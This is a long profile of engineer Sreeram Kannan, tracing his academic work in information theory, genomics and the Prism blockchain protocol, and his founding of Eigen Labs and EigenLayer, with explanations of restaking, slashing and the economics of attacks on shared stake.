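# Sreeram Kannan: from information theory at the University of Washington to EigenLayer and Eigen Labs

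## Education and academic career, from Chennai to the University of Washington

Sreeram Kannan, an engineer, founded Eigen Labs, the Seattle company behind EigenLayer, a protocol that lets new services borrow security from the Ethereum blockchain. Before that, he was a tenured professor at the University of Washington. People interested in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, mostly come across his name through EigenCloud, the company's newer computing platform. According to *Sreeram Kannan*, a short profile in The Big Whale, he presents EigenCloud as verifiable cloud infrastructure for what he calls the agentic era.

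### Blockchains, stake and slashing

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, keep so that nobody has to trust any single one. Each node holds a copy and checks new entries against it. The entries come in batches called blocks, and every block contains a short cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it. Changing an old entry breaks all the fingerprints that follow, so the other nodes can detect the change.

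The copies are only useful if they match, and keeping them matched is hard. Suppose someone owns ten coins and sends all ten to each of two sellers at the same moment. Each payment looks valid by itself, but nodes in Tokyo may receive one first and nodes in Paris the other. If every node recorded whichever arrived first, their copies would differ. A consensus protocol is the set of rules nodes use to agree on one order of transactions, even though messages arrive late and some nodes may cheat.

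A simple majority vote won't work here because anyone can join an open network, and one person can rent enough machines to outvote everybody else. So the protocol must weigh votes by something expensive. Bitcoin uses computing work. Since September 2022, Ethereum has used proof of stake, in which people who want to help run it lock up ether, its currency, as a deposit (the stake), and a larger deposit carries more weight. In return they earn something like interest, which is why most of them do it, according to CoinDesk's *EigenLayer's Sreeram Kannan* (2024).

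The protocol can also slash a deposit, which means destroying or taking part of it when someone can show that its owner broke the rules. Participants sign their messages with private keys, so a participant who signs two different blocks for the same place in the record produces two contradictory signatures. Anyone who finds the pair can submit it, and the software cuts the deposit without a ruling from a court or company. On Ethereum, a participant who goes offline loses small amounts over time, while slashing applies to provable contradictions like the double signature, so CoinDesk is slightly too harsh when it lists going offline among the offences that risk slashing. The penalties differ because going offline doesn't prove wrongdoing, since the machine may just be unplugged.

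Kannan explained on the podcast Zero Knowledge in 2023 that on most blockchains every node downloads and stores exactly the same data. The bandwidth of a single node therefore limits the speed of the whole system. This can be seen as a problem about communication networks, the subject Kannan studied first.

### Chennai, Bangalore and Illinois

Kannan grew up in Chennai, in southern India. He was drawn to pure mathematics at first but took his degrees in engineering. The entry on him in IQ.wiki, an online cryptocurrency encyclopedia, lists a bachelor's degree in electronics and communication engineering from the College of Engineering, Guindy (2002–2006), and a master's in telecommunications from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore (2006–2008).

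There is little evidence that Kannan attended the College of Engineering, Guindy. A profile by Thejaswini MA, which circulates in a rough translation, places him at the "Guidance College of Engineering", presumably a garbled version of the name. According to Thejaswini MA, he worked there on ANUSAT, a small student-designed satellite, and the project got him interested in complex systems.

Kannan's time in Bangalore is better documented. In February 2008, then publishing as K. Sreeram, he gave the institute's electrical communication department as his address in *Multi-hop Cooperative Wireless Networks* (Sreeram, Birenjith and Kumar, 2008). The institute awarded him its SVC Aiya medal the same year, according to the biography on UW Blockchain Lab's *Team* page.

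In 2008 he moved to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. According to CoinDesk, he earned a second master's degree there, in mathematics, and then a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. IQ.wiki, however, gives overlapping dates, 2008 to 2012 for the doctorate and 2009 to 2011 for the mathematics degree, so he probably studied for both at the same time.

Kannan's doctoral adviser was Pramod Viswanath, and his field was information theory, the mathematical study of how much data a channel or network can carry reliably and how to do so. In his thesis, *Layering principles for wireless networks* (Kannan, 2013), he studied how much a wireless network can carry when many separate pairs communicate through it at once, and proved that a fairly simple layered design comes close to the theoretical limit. He graduated in December 2012, and in 2013 the university gave the thesis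 its Van Valkenburg award for an outstanding dissertation.

In Thejaswini MA's retelling, Kannan judged his work more harshly. He had spent six years on long-standing problems, and when he solved them, about twenty people in his subfield noticed. Six years fits the other dates only if his time in Bangalore is included. He then drew a graph of technical depth against impact and placed his work where depth was high and impact was low. His dissertation prize is largely consistent with this account, because it shows that specialists at his own university thought highly of the work, and he doesn't seem to have doubted that.

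### From wireless networks to genomes

From 2012 to 2014 Kannan was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, with a visiting post at Stanford. He changed fields for the first time during these years.

The reasons he gives for this change and the later one come from interviews years afterwards, when he was already known as a founder, and his accounts may have become tidier over time. Dated documents, where they exist, can at least confirm the order of events.

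The first story is about a lecture at Berkeley on synthetic genomics, the design and construction of genomes. Thejaswini MA dates the lecture to 2012 and names the speaker as the geneticist Craig Venter. Kannan told CoinDesk that reprogramming living things struck him as "much more fun" than getting people to download more data on their phones.

After the lecture, he went into computational genomics rather than building organisms. He worked on algorithms that reconstruct genetic sequences from the fragments that laboratory machines can read, and IQ.wiki describes his Berkeley research as an information-theoretic approach to assembling RNA sequences. He could largely apply the methods he already knew to a new kind of data, which may be part of why the move went so quickly.

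While Kannan was looking for a faculty job, an interviewer at Caltech asked what he would invent if he had unlimited money, unlimited talent and thirty years. According to Thejaswini MA, he had no answer and didn't get the job. He evidently now uses the story to explain himself, since a16z crypto advertises the lesson of "a bungled interview question" in its podcast conversation with him, *You better have a 30-year goal (with Eigen Labs)*.

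Kannan became an assistant professor at the University of Washington in Seattle in 2014. According to Thejaswini MA, he then set himself a thirty-year project to work out how living systems store information. In 2017 he received a CAREER award, which the US National Science Foundation gives to promising early-career faculty. A news item from the university's department of electrical and computer engineering (UW ECE) lists his topic as "Information-Theoretic Methods for RNA Analytics". That July, the department announced in *Professor Kannan receives NSF grant to improve groundbreaking nanopore sequencing of DNA* (2017) that he would lead a $1.2 million collaborative grant from the same foundation.

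His genomics work was going well in 2017 by the usual academic measures, so the second change is harder to explain than the first.

### From genomes to blockchains

Kannan's explanation has two parts, a push and a pull.

One of his students proposed using a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on a difficult DNA-sequencing problem. Kannan objected because he had spent years refining mathematical methods for such problems and didn't believe a network could beat them. He told CoinDesk that two weeks later the network had beaten his best results. He concluded that the kind of algorithm he designed would be obsolete within five or ten years, because "AI will do everything". Rather than go deeper into AI-driven biology, he decided to find something else to do.

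That is a lot to conclude from one result. Neither CoinDesk nor Thejaswini MA names the student, the year or the benchmark, so it is unclear how badly his methods lost or whether they also lost on other problems. The story is better evidence of what moved him than of the state of the field. He did not drop either subject completely. His university listing still includes artificial intelligence and computational biology among his interests, along with information theory, networks and blockchains.

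In 2017 Kannan's PhD adviser, who was Viswanath according to the Illinois dissertation record, called to tell him about the spectacular rise of Bitcoin. Thejaswini MA writes that Kannan at first wondered why he should give up genomics for what looked like speculation. But when he read further, he found that Bitcoin handled few transactions, and slowly, and he recognized the problem. "This is what I had studied in my PhD," he told CoinDesk, referring to how to get the most out of a network of equals with no one in charge. Around then he also read *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari's popular history of humankind, and took from it an argument about large-scale human cooperation that he has repeated ever since. By early 2018, in his words, he was ready "to go all in".

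The order of events in this account holds up. Decentralised.co's *Human Coordination Engines*, the notes to another podcast with Kannan, gives the same sequence of wireless networks, genomics and then an adviser's encouragement towards blockchains. Kannan is very likely the source of all these versions, so their agreement proves little about his motives. The independent evidence, his 2012 thesis and the two genomics awards of 2017, fits the sequence. Weiss (2023), in the Fortune article *Professor behind EigenLabs gets $50 million funding, promises to upgrade Ethereum network*, omits genomics and goes straight from the wireless research to a growing interest in blockchains. The omission looks like a reporter saving space, since the genomics grants are on record.

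The change was also more gradual than "all in" suggests. Kannan stayed at the university and directed its Blockchain Lab. The lab's team page lists doctoral students with varied interests: Soubhik Deb was designing decentralised systems for the web, Bowen Xue worked on both blockchains and computational biology, and Robert Raynor studied machine learning and causality. In 2019 the department gave Kannan its outstanding teaching award.

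He also received tenure. He became an associate professor sometime between July 2017, when the department still called him an assistant professor, and March 2023, when Weiss called him an associate professor.

### When he left the university

Published accounts disagree about when his academic career ended. Blockworks' speaker biography, *Sreeram Kannan*, gives the earliest date, stating that he "left academia in 2018".

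Taken literally, that is wrong. It is hard to reconcile with his 2019 teaching award. Himanshu Asnani's personal web page lists a research post at the University of Washington that began in February 2018, with Kannan as adviser. Kline, in *Everything you need to know about Eigen Layer*, introduced him as both director of the university's Blockchain Lab and founder of EigenLayer, which did not exist in 2018. He has been chief executive since July 2021. In March 2023 Weiss still described him as both founder and associate professor, and reported that he had taken leave from the university to start a company, which would have let him keep his post.

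The 2018 date still probably has some basis. By his own account, Kannan committed himself to blockchains that year, and a biographer could easily have mistaken that for a resignation. He may also have spent time away from academia. Thejaswini MA writes that he went back to it after a first blockchain venture failed to raise money, which implies that he had left to some degree, but doesn't say when.

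Kannan's regular professorship appears to have ended by December 2024, when CoinDesk called him an affiliate professor, a title universities give to people whose main job is elsewhere. The Blockchain Lab's page still lists him as an associate professor, but it is undated and the most recent honour in his biography there is from 2021, so it is not reliable evidence of his current position. UW ECE's *Affiliate Faculty* lists him as "Affiliate Associate Professor", as does a later version with several new names. Other recent biographies also describe his regular post as over. Devcon's *Sreeram Kannan*, written for an Ethereum conference, calls him "previously a tenured professor", and Entrepreneur's *Sreeram Kannan* calls him a "former tenured professor".

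Most likely, Kannan turned to blockchains in 2018 while remaining on the faculty, later went on leave to build a company, and gave up his tenured post between March 2023 and December 2024. The December 2024 date is solid, but the March 2023 date depends on Fortune having had his title right, and publications sometimes print a title after it has lapsed. He still holds an affiliate appointment in the department.

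## Research on networks, genomes and blockchains

### How much a wireless network can carry

In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate in bits per transmission. A sender who codes the data well can make errors as rare as she likes at any rate below capacity, but not above it. For a single radio link the capacity is log₂(1 + S), where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power, so doubling the signal power adds at most one bit per transmission.

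Capacity is much harder to compute for networks. Suppose there are k senders, each with its own receiver, and the other devices relay their messages. The capacity is then the set of all combinations of k rates that the network can support at once, and in 2011 nobody knew how to compute it in general. In *Capacity of Multiple Unicast in Wireless Networks* (2011), Kannan and Viswanath instead looked for a simple design that provably comes close to capacity.

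They measured closeness against an upper limit called the cut-set bound. If a line is drawn around any group of devices, all messages from senders inside the group to receivers outside must cross it, so the combined rate of those messages can't exceed what can get across. The cut-set bound combines the limits from all such lines. For wired networks with two-way links, Leighton and Rao had already proved that ordinary routing, which passes data along paths, comes within a factor of order log k of this bound. With one-way links, the gap can be far larger.

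Unlike a signal on a wire, a radio transmission reaches every device in range, and signals that arrive together add up. In a layered architecture, devices that share a channel handle this among themselves with a good coding scheme, which turns the noisy channel into a set of reliable bit pipes. The network as a whole only routes bits through these pipes. Each relay must fully decode a message before passing it on, so relays can't use more sophisticated schemes that forward rough copies of the noisy signals they receive.

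The links share a medium, though, which a model that gives each link its own fixed capacity can't represent. Suppose two transmitters reach the same receiver, each with S = 15. Either one could deliver log₂(16) = 4 bits alone, but together they deliver log₂(31), or about 4.95 bits, rather than 8. The polymatroidal model therefore adds a joint limit for every set of links that meet at a device. These limits must show diminishing returns, as in this example, where the second transmitter adds less than one bit. That property is enough to extend the log k theorem from wired networks.

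If at most d devices share a channel and frequency planning prevents interference between channels, the layered scheme achieves, to within a factor of order log k, the cut-set bound of a network with 1/d of the power. With d = 4, the lower power reduces a link's capacity by at most two bits per transmission. The guarantee is weaker for networks in which transmissions interfere and signal strengths fluctuate quickly. The power is then divided by about 0.86d³, where d is now the largest number of neighbours any device has. With d = 4, that is a factor of 55, and a link can lose nearly six bits per transmission.

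For a thousand pairs, log k is between seven and ten depending on the base, before any hidden constant, which is a large factor for a practical phone network. But the theorem holds for any layout of devices. Some networks have a gap of order log k between routing and the cut-set bound, so no sharper analysis could remove the factor for all of them. Other researchers had already found that separating the layers falls short of the optimum even with two senders, two relays and two receivers, so layering could give only an approximate result.

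The main theorem requires links that work equally well in both directions. When a transmission reaches some receivers but not others, local schemes fall far short of the bound unless the receivers acknowledge what arrived.

### Codes that neural networks learned

Kannan then returned to feedback, this time with neural networks. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so the receiver can correct errors, and people have traditionally designed both the code and the decoder by hand. In *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning* (2018), Kim, Jiang and colleagues, including Kannan and Viswanath, kept the standard codes and trained a neural network to decode them. After training on 12,000 examples of 100-bit messages, the network matched the optimal decoder almost everywhere, even on messages of 10,000 bits. Engineers already had an efficient optimal decoder for these codes, so the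 result showed what a network could learn but did not improve on the state of the art. The network was also larger, with 200 internal values where the classical decoder tracks four states. It did beat the usual rules of thumb on channels with bursts of interference.

Most of the same team, including Kannan, then had a neural network design the code itself. *Deepcode* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) is a code for channels where the receiver sends back every value it receives. Shannon had proved that such feedback doesn't raise capacity. It can make short messages much more reliable, but no practical code had exploited this well. Deepcode sends 50 raw bits, then 100 corrective values computed from those bits and the noise that affected them. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 decibels, it made roughly a thousandth as many bit errors as the classical Schalkwijk–Kailath scheme, partly because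 rounding errors in the simulation dominated the older scheme's results. It made about a hundredth as many errors as a turbo code from the LTE phone standard, which uses no feedback.

A plain recurrent network gained nothing from feedback. It began to work only after the researchers imposed a send-then-correct structure from information theory. The need for that structure is slightly at odds with what Kannan concluded from his student's sequencing result, that algorithms like his would soon be obsolete.

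*Deepcode and Modulo-SK are Designed for Different Settings* (2020), the team's reply to a comparison with a rival scheme, objects that the rival lets the receiver encode its feedback, while Deepcode works with raw received values. It also acknowledges that realistically noisy feedback remained an important open problem. In *Interpreting Deepcode, a learned feedback code* (2024), Zhou, Devroye and colleagues call Deepcode the first deep-learned feedback code and rebuild it as an interpretable model that performs about as well. Research on such codes continues with *Deep Broadcast Feedback Codes* (2025), which treats one sender with several receivers, and *MaskCode* (2026), which uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

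### Assembling RNA from fragments

Cells copy genes into RNA. In humans and many other organisms, a gene contains segments called exons, which the cell can join in different combinations, so one gene can yield several RNA transcripts. Common sequencing machines read these transcripts as millions of fragments, often 50 to 100 letters long, and an assembler has to determine which transcripts the fragments came from. Transcripts of the same gene share exons, so a fragment from a shared exon could belong to any of them.

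Kannan, Hui and colleagues (2016), in *Shannon*, approached this as information theorists approach a channel, by asking whether the fragments contain enough information to determine the transcripts. They then built an assembler, also called Shannon, designed to reconstruct the transcripts whenever the information is sufficient. David Tse, a Stanford information theorist and co-author, presented the approach in a talk at the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre. He argued that efficient algorithms can reach the information limit even though the general assembly problem is computationally intractable.

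The main insight is that unequal amounts help identify transcripts. Cells make far more of some transcripts than of others, which helps even though the rare ones are hard to find. *RefShannon* (Mao, Pachter and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that Kannan co-authored, gives a small example. The fragments show exons A and B each joined to C, and C joined to both D and E. The transcripts could be ACE and BCD, or ACD and BCE. Suppose the A–C and C–E junctions each appear once, while B–C and C–D each appear four times. Then ACE and BCD account for every count, and any other explanation needs at least three transcripts. If all four counts were equal, nobody could tell the two pairings apart.

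Shannon therefore looks for the smallest set of transcripts that reproduces the counts. StringTie, a popular alternative, repeatedly extracts the heaviest path, which can produce false transcripts. For example, if ACE occurs 15 times, BCD 10 times and FCD 8 times, the C–D junction has a count of 18. A greedy program that follows the largest counts then starts with ACD, which doesn't exist.

Kannan and his co-authors proved that their algorithm solves every solvable case in time proportional to its size. The proof assumes enough variety in the amounts and no loops in the graph of overlapping fragments. *ClusTrast*, a paper on a later assembler, notes that Kannan and his co-authors don't address data that break these conditions. That assembler still uses Shannon, but on small clusters of fragments, where violations are less likely.

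RefShannon adds a known genome as a guide. The researchers simulated three datasets of 150 million reads or read pairs from 207,266 human transcripts, and counted a transcript as recovered if more than 90% of it matched. With false positives held equal, RefShannon's sensitivity was 22% higher than that of the next best program on simulated kidney-cell data, 13.5% higher on lymphoblastoid cells (a line of immune cells) and 10.6% higher on embryonic stem cells. It also did best on real data, with between 115 and 184 million reads or pairs per dataset, but that test was weaker because it didn't penalize false transcripts. Nobody can tell a false transcript from an undiscovered one in real cells, so the researchers counted only known transcripts recovered and ran every program at its most sensitive setting.

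Mao and colleagues report that the original Shannon recovers more transcripts than StringTie when there are plenty of fragments, even without a genome to guide it, but does worse on rare transcripts because its graph breaks into pieces. Other biologists still used it. *The Oyster River Protocol* runs it alongside two other assemblers, partly because the three work so differently, and *De novo transcriptome assembly* compares ten programs, including Shannon, on nine datasets.

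### Prism and the limits of a blockchain

Tse and Viswanath were also Kannan's co-authors on Prism, a redesign of Bitcoin's consensus protocol. *Prism* (Bagaria, Kannan and colleagues, 2018) starts from the limits of the physical network. If the network can carry C transactions per second, no blockchain on it can confirm more than C per second. If a message takes D seconds to cross the network, no blockchain on it can confirm a transaction in less than D seconds. Bitcoin was far from both limits, handling around ten transactions per second and taking between minutes and hours to confirm them.

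In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to solve puzzles that let them add blocks. Honest miners extend the longest chain they have seen. An attacker trying to reverse a payment can build a rival branch in secret and publish it once it is longer, so a careful seller waits until several blocks have been added after the payment. If the attacker has 30% of the computing power, waiting for six blocks (about an hour) still leaves a 15% chance of reversal. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 takes thirty blocks, or five hours.

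Easier puzzles would produce blocks faster, but each block takes time to reach other miners. Miners who haven't yet received the newest block keep building on the previous one, and the chain forks. Only one branch survives, so honest miners' work on the other is wasted. An attacker who builds a single branch in private avoids this waste, so their share of the useful work rises.

The analysis puts a number on this. Let β be the attacker's share of the computing power and f the average number of blocks that all miners find during one network delay. Honest miners make safe progress in those delays when they find exactly one block, which happens at a rate of (1 − β)f · e^(−(1 − β)f). This has to exceed the attacker's rate, βf. Solving for f gives

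f < ln((1 − β)/β) / (1 − β).

A single chain must grow more slowly to withstand a stronger attacker. It can grow by up to about 1.2 blocks per delay if the attacker has 30% of the power, but only 0.36 at 45% and 0.08 at 49%.

Prism avoids this by dividing the roles of a Bitcoin block among three types of block. A Bitcoin block carries transactions, is a candidate for a place in the record, and votes for earlier blocks by building on them. In Prism, transaction blocks carry the payments. Proposer blocks carry only pointers to transaction blocks and other proposer blocks, and they compete for each place in the record. Voter blocks form many separate chains (1,000 in the simulations), and each chain casts one vote for each place. The proposer block with the most votes wins the place, and the sequence of winners determines the order of all transactions.

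Miners can't choose which kind of block to make. Each miner works on all kinds at once by solving a single puzzle, and the effectively random solution determines the kind. An attacker therefore can't concentrate mining power on a few voter chains.

In Prism, voter and proposer chains still have to grow slowly, but transaction blocks don't affect security, so miners can produce them as fast as the network can carry them. Prism reserves 90% of the bandwidth for these blocks. In the worst case, the attacker's blocks are all empty, which leaves a throughput of 0.9(1 − β)C, where β is the attacker's share of mining power and C is the network's capacity. With β = 0.3, that is 63% of capacity, compared with the 70% that is the most any protocol could guarantee.

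The gain in speed comes from the number of votes. Against an attacker with 30% of the power, a single chain needs 24 blocks on top of a payment to reduce the risk of reversal to one in a thousand. With 1,000 votes in Prism, each only two blocks deep, the attacker can reverse any one vote with a probability of 0.45, which would be far too risky for a single chain. But he needs to reverse more than 500 votes and can expect to reverse only about 450. His chance of success is about one in a thousand. This calculation assumes separate races on each chain, but the formal proof also covers attackers who coordinate across chains.

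Under the theorem, the expected confirmation time for ordinary payments is proportional to D and hardly depends on how much certainty the recipient wants, up to a very high level. But the constants are so large that, with β = 0.3 and a delay of one second, the formula gives about 337,000 seconds, or nearly four days, which is longer than Bitcoin takes. The authors leave the true constants to later research and use simulations to estimate realistic times.

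They simulated 1,000 voter chains, each with a block every ten seconds, and compared Prism with a single longest chain running at the same rate. Prism confirmed ordinary payments much faster. An attacker with 25% of the power who tried to keep two candidates tied roughly doubled Prism's confirmation time, and one who published empty blocks added 15 to 20 seconds. Prism loses most of its advantage when someone publicly spends the same coins twice and an attacker keeps the votes balanced, and it becomes slower than the single chain as the attacker approaches half the power.

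Later work by a team that included Bagaria, Tse and Viswanath, but not Kannan, supports the throughput claim. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Prism Removes Consensus Bottleneck for Smart Contracts*, report that an earlier implementation raised Bitcoin's throughput by about four orders of magnitude. They ran Ethereum's software on top of Prism with 100 nodes and found that it ran nearly as fast as it did with no consensus protocol. They used a random process to simulate mining instead of having miners solve real puzzles, so the experiment gives good evidence about message handling but little about how miners would behave with money at stake.

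### How far the likeness with wireless networks goes

Kannan told CoinDesk that he had already met Bitcoin's problem in his doctorate, and Prism's method supports this. The wireless paper and the Prism paper both derive an upper limit from the physical network, then prove that a fairly simple design comes close to it. Both designs do this by separating jobs that other designs combine. Prism also borrows from list decoding, a technique in coding theory in which a decoder may return a short list of candidate messages when it can't identify a single one. Similarly, Prism confirms an ordinary payment before the winning proposer block is certain, provided the payment will end up in the record whichever block wins.

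The mathematics overlaps much less. Prism describes the whole network with two numbers, C and D, so it leaves out the interference, cuts and joint link limits of the wireless paper. Its security proof builds on an analysis of Bitcoin by Garay and colleagues.

Much of the difference comes from adversaries. In the wireless paper, every device follows the protocol, and the only interference is random noise, which doesn't adapt to the code. Prism's attacker watches the honest nodes before acting, and can withhold blocks until the most damaging moment and choose the order in which each node receives its messages. More noise lowers a radio link's capacity but never to zero, so a sender can still get a message through by taking longer, whereas waiting longer doesn't help against an attacker with more than half the computing power.

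The goals also differ. A wireless receiver tries to recover a message that someone sent, while blockchain nodes often have no correct order of transactions to recover and need only agree on one. Kannan's comparison fairly explains why the blockchain problem looked familiar to him, but his doctoral theorems would not have solved it.

### Data availability and incentives

Even a perfect Prism can't exceed C, because every node still downloads every transaction. Exceeding C requires letting nodes skip most of the data, but then a publisher could announce a block and withhold part of its contents, so that nobody can check it. The simplest solution, which Wang and colleagues use, is for a node to set a block aside until it has received everything the block refers to, but a node that is trying to avoid the download can't do that.

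Coding theory offers a solution. The publisher must encode the block into twice as many pieces, any half of which are enough to rebuild it. To make the block unrecoverable, he would have to withhold more than half the pieces. A node could detect this with a small random sample, since the chance of receiving all of twenty requested pieces would be less than one in a million. The nodes also need evidence that he encoded the data correctly, and providing it efficiently is a separate research problem. Eigen Labs later built a product, EigenDA, around data availability.

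Prism also leaves out incentives. Bagaria and colleagues divide participants into honest and corrupt, and state that they don't model rational users, who may break the rules when they can profit from it. Deposits and slashing target these users. Kannan's next ideas concerned what secures a chain. According to CoinDesk, he proposed a new security model to the blockchain project Cardano, and this work eventually led to restaking.

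## Founding Eigen Labs and building EigenLayer

### Earlier ventures

Before Eigen Labs, Kannan helped start a wireless company and failed at two blockchain ventures. He and Viswanath founded the wireless company, Aira Technologies, in 2019 with two former Qualcomm colleagues, Anand Chandrasekher and RaviKiran Gopalan. Aira uses machine learning to make wireless links more efficient, so that network operators need fewer base stations. It raised $5 million in early 2020 and another $8 million by September 2021, according to *RAVIKIRAN GOPALAN* from Notre Dame's IDEA Center. Chandrasekher became chief executive and Gopalan chief technology officer, so Kannan probably didn't run the company day to day.

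One of the blockchain ventures was a marketplace for NFTs, unique digital tokens often attached to artworks. Kannan closed it in under a year and told CoinDesk that he could only build things that he or his core team would use themselves. The other was Trifecta, a new blockchain he couldn't raise the money for. A new blockchain needs its own network of computers, and borrowing Ethereum's would have saved him from having to build one. He describes EigenLayer in DL News' *EigenLayer moves past the drama with $11bn in deposits* as "a mechanism to solve my own problem". According to CoinDesk, he proposed the security design to Cardano after the marketplace. CoinDesk doesn't describe the design, and the only reason it gives for his ending up on Ethereum instead is that Ethereum is the most widely used platform of its kind.

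Weiss dates the founding of Eigen Labs to 2021, which fits Kannan's own account. In *EigenLayer*, a research talk published in February 2023, Kannan (2023) mentioned four and a half years of work on blockchains and about a year of building the company. If he started on blockchains in early 2018, he gave the talk in mid-2022 and began building the company around mid-2021.

It is less clear who founded Eigen Labs with Kannan. Blockworks has called him a co-founder without naming another, while CoinDesk and Weiss name only Kannan. Two of his doctoral students from the Blockchain Lab, Soubhik Deb and Robert Raynor, were working at Eigen Labs by January 2024. Kannan told CoinDesk that everybody in one of his failed ventures had a PhD from Stanford, MIT or the University of Washington, so this time he wanted communicators and business people too.

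### How restaking works

Ethereum's nodes run ordinary Ethereum applications themselves, so those applications get Ethereum's security automatically. Some services can't work this way because they depend on things the nodes don't check. An oracle, for example, reports outside facts such as prices, and a bridge moves assets between blockchains. The EigenLayer white paper, *The Restaking Collective*, calls these actively validated services, or AVSs. Before EigenLayer, such a service usually had to issue its own token and persuade people to stake it.

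If a service wants $10 billion of stake and stakers expect a 5% return, it has to pay them $500 million a year on top of its operating costs. Kannan said in his talk that 94% of the rewards in proof-of-stake systems go to the people who supply the capital and 6% to those who do the work. On those figures, cutting operating costs by 90% would lower the total bill by only about 5%.

Restaking uses capital that is already staked. Someone who runs an Ethereum validator, a machine that takes part in consensus, sets its withdrawal address to EigenLayer's contracts, which are programs on Ethereum. The staked ether keeps securing Ethereum, but it can only be withdrawn through those contracts, which can withhold some of it. People who hold liquid staking tokens, which are tradable claims on ether that someone else has staked, can deposit those instead.

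Many depositors don't want to run extra software, so they delegate their stake to an operator, who chooses which AVSs to serve and runs the software for each. Every AVS has a contract on Ethereum that sets the terms for payment and penalties. The operator keeps part of the fees and passes the rest on to the depositors. If someone proves to the contract that the operator cheated, EigenLayer freezes the stake and cuts it at withdrawal. Depositors who delegated to that operator also lose money, even if they had no part in the cheating.

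A renting service therefore has to cover only its running costs and the stakers' extra risk. The white paper puts the extra cost of capital at "theoretically zero", provided that honest operators can never lose their stake. A bug in an AVS's slashing contract could break that condition by destroying honest deposits, and bugs are most likely in new services. The team acknowledged this and proposed security audits, plus a committee of well-known community members who could veto a slashing but not start one. Stakers then have to trust the committee to block mistaken penalties, and services have to trust it to allow correct ones. EigenCloud's *Whitepapers* now warns readers that parts of the original design have changed.

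### When an attack pays

Cryptoeconomic security means that an attack costs more in lost deposits than it earns. The white paper calls these two amounts the cost of corruption and the profit from corruption. With restaking, one deposit can back many services, so comparing the two amounts for each service separately isn't enough.

Suppose $100 million of stake backs three services, each worth $40 million to an attacker, and that a successful attack requires the whole stake. Attacking one service costs $100 million and earns $40 million, so attackers have no financial reason to do it. Attacking all three at once still costs $100 million, because the contracts can destroy the same deposit only once, but it earns $120 million, for a profit of $20 million.

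If half the stake is enough to control a service, an attack costs only $50 million. That is still enough to deter an attack on a single service, but attacking any two earns $80 million.

The EigenLayer team described this problem in the white paper, using a case where $8 million of stake backs ten services with $2 million in each. They also gave a test for safety. For each service, a staker multiplies her share of the stake behind it by the profit from attacking it, then divides by the fraction of stake an attack needs. If every staker's stake is larger than the sum of these amounts over all her services, no group of stakers can profit from an attack. In the example above, passing this test requires more than $120 million of stake if an attack needs all of it, and more than $240 million if it needs half.

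The team planned to publish a dashboard showing which operators had spread their stake too thin. They also suggested that services limit what an attacker could steal, for instance by having a bridge cap the value it moves before a slashing can take effect. Kannan argued in his talk that when stake is spread too thin, fees rise and more people deposit. That may well happen over months, but an attack can happen in minutes. The test also depends on the profit from each attack, which nobody knows with much precision.

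A system that is secure by this definition may not protect its users. If an attacker loses $100 million to steal $40 million, the victims are still out $40 million. In *STAKESURE*, Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) therefore proposed a stronger standard under which no honest user ever loses money, because the system compensates the people an attack harms.

### Buterin's warning

In May 2023, just before EigenLayer opened, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin published an essay, *Don't Overload Ethereum's Consensus*. He worried about what people would do after a failure. In an emergency, Ethereum's users can agree to switch to a new version of the record, which is called forking. They did this in 2016 after a thief took about $50 million in ether from The DAO, an investment fund, and the decision split the community.

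*Is EigenLayer Overloading Ethereum's Consensus?*, a post on EigenLayer's forum, quotes Buterin as calling the use of staked ether for a second purpose "fundamentally fine". He objected to services that count on the community to fork Ethereum when they fail. A service could become so large that its users expect a rescue, and Buterin wanted the community to resist "all attempts to create such expectations", according to Blockworks' *Don’t Overuse Social Consensus, Vitalik Warns*.

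There was also a more mechanical danger, because a validator needs at least 32 ether. An analyst explained in DL News' *‘Treat restaking like AI’* that if another protocol's rules cut many validators' balances below that minimum at once, Ethereum could force them out and lose some of its own security.

Kannan agreed with Buterin almost immediately. He advised developers not to build complex financial products on restaking, not to rely on Ethereum to fork for them, and not to use subjective slashing, in which other participants vote on who misbehaved, so a dishonest majority could punish honest participants. He told DL News that the uses he had in mind for EigenLayer involved either faults that software can prove or no slashing at all. On the Bankless podcast, he again said he "completely agrees" that there should be no bailouts. Giove, who wrote up the interview, found this only partly reassuring,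 since good intentions don't limit systemic risk.

The white paper is less consistent than Kannan was. The team writes that nobody can expect Ethereum to fork to compensate victims, especially when few stakers take part. In the next sentence, they say the community may coordinate a fork if many stakers misbehave and a critical service fails. That prediction is quite plausible, but it is also close to the expectation Buterin wanted to prevent.

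Ruling out subjective slashing left a gap, because software can't prove every obvious fault. If most operators report that ether costs one dollar, everyone can see that they are lying, but there is no way to prove it in a smart contract. The EIGEN token, which the company announced in April 2024, is meant for such cases. Challengers can create a new version of the token in which the liars have lost their stake, and users decide which version to accept, without Ethereum itself having to fork. This still relies on people agreeing about what happened, but it puts EIGEN at risk instead of Ethereum's consensus.

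### Losses that spread

Buterin's argument was informal, but *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) studied mathematically how far a loss can spread. Roughgarden has an interest in the subject because he also works at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Eigen Labs. This doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

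If each service in the earlier example were instead worth $30 million to an attacker, a joint attack on all three would earn $90 million and cost $100 million, so the system would be safe. If a software error then destroyed $12 million of stake, the attack would cost only $88 million and become profitable. In a larger network, the stake lost in one attack can make the next one profitable, and so on.

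Durvasula and Roughgarden showed that a safety margin limits this. Let ψ be the fraction of all stake that disappears in the first shock, and let γ be the margin, so that every possible attack costs at least 1 + γ times what it earns. The total fraction lost, including any attacks that follow, is then at most

(1 + 1/γ)ψ.

With a 10% margin, γ is 0.1 and the multiplier is 11, so a shock that destroys 0.1% of the stake can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1%. With a 1% margin, the limit for the same shock is 10.1%. This bound can't be improved in general, because for any margin some networks come arbitrarily close to it.

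They also found that having plenty of stake isn't enough to protect a service. For example, three validators might each have one unit of stake, with each pair securing one of three services worth one unit each. Each service then has twice the stake it seems to need. But if one validator disappears, the other two control all three services and can earn three units by giving up two. A service's safety therefore also depends on validators that don't secure it.

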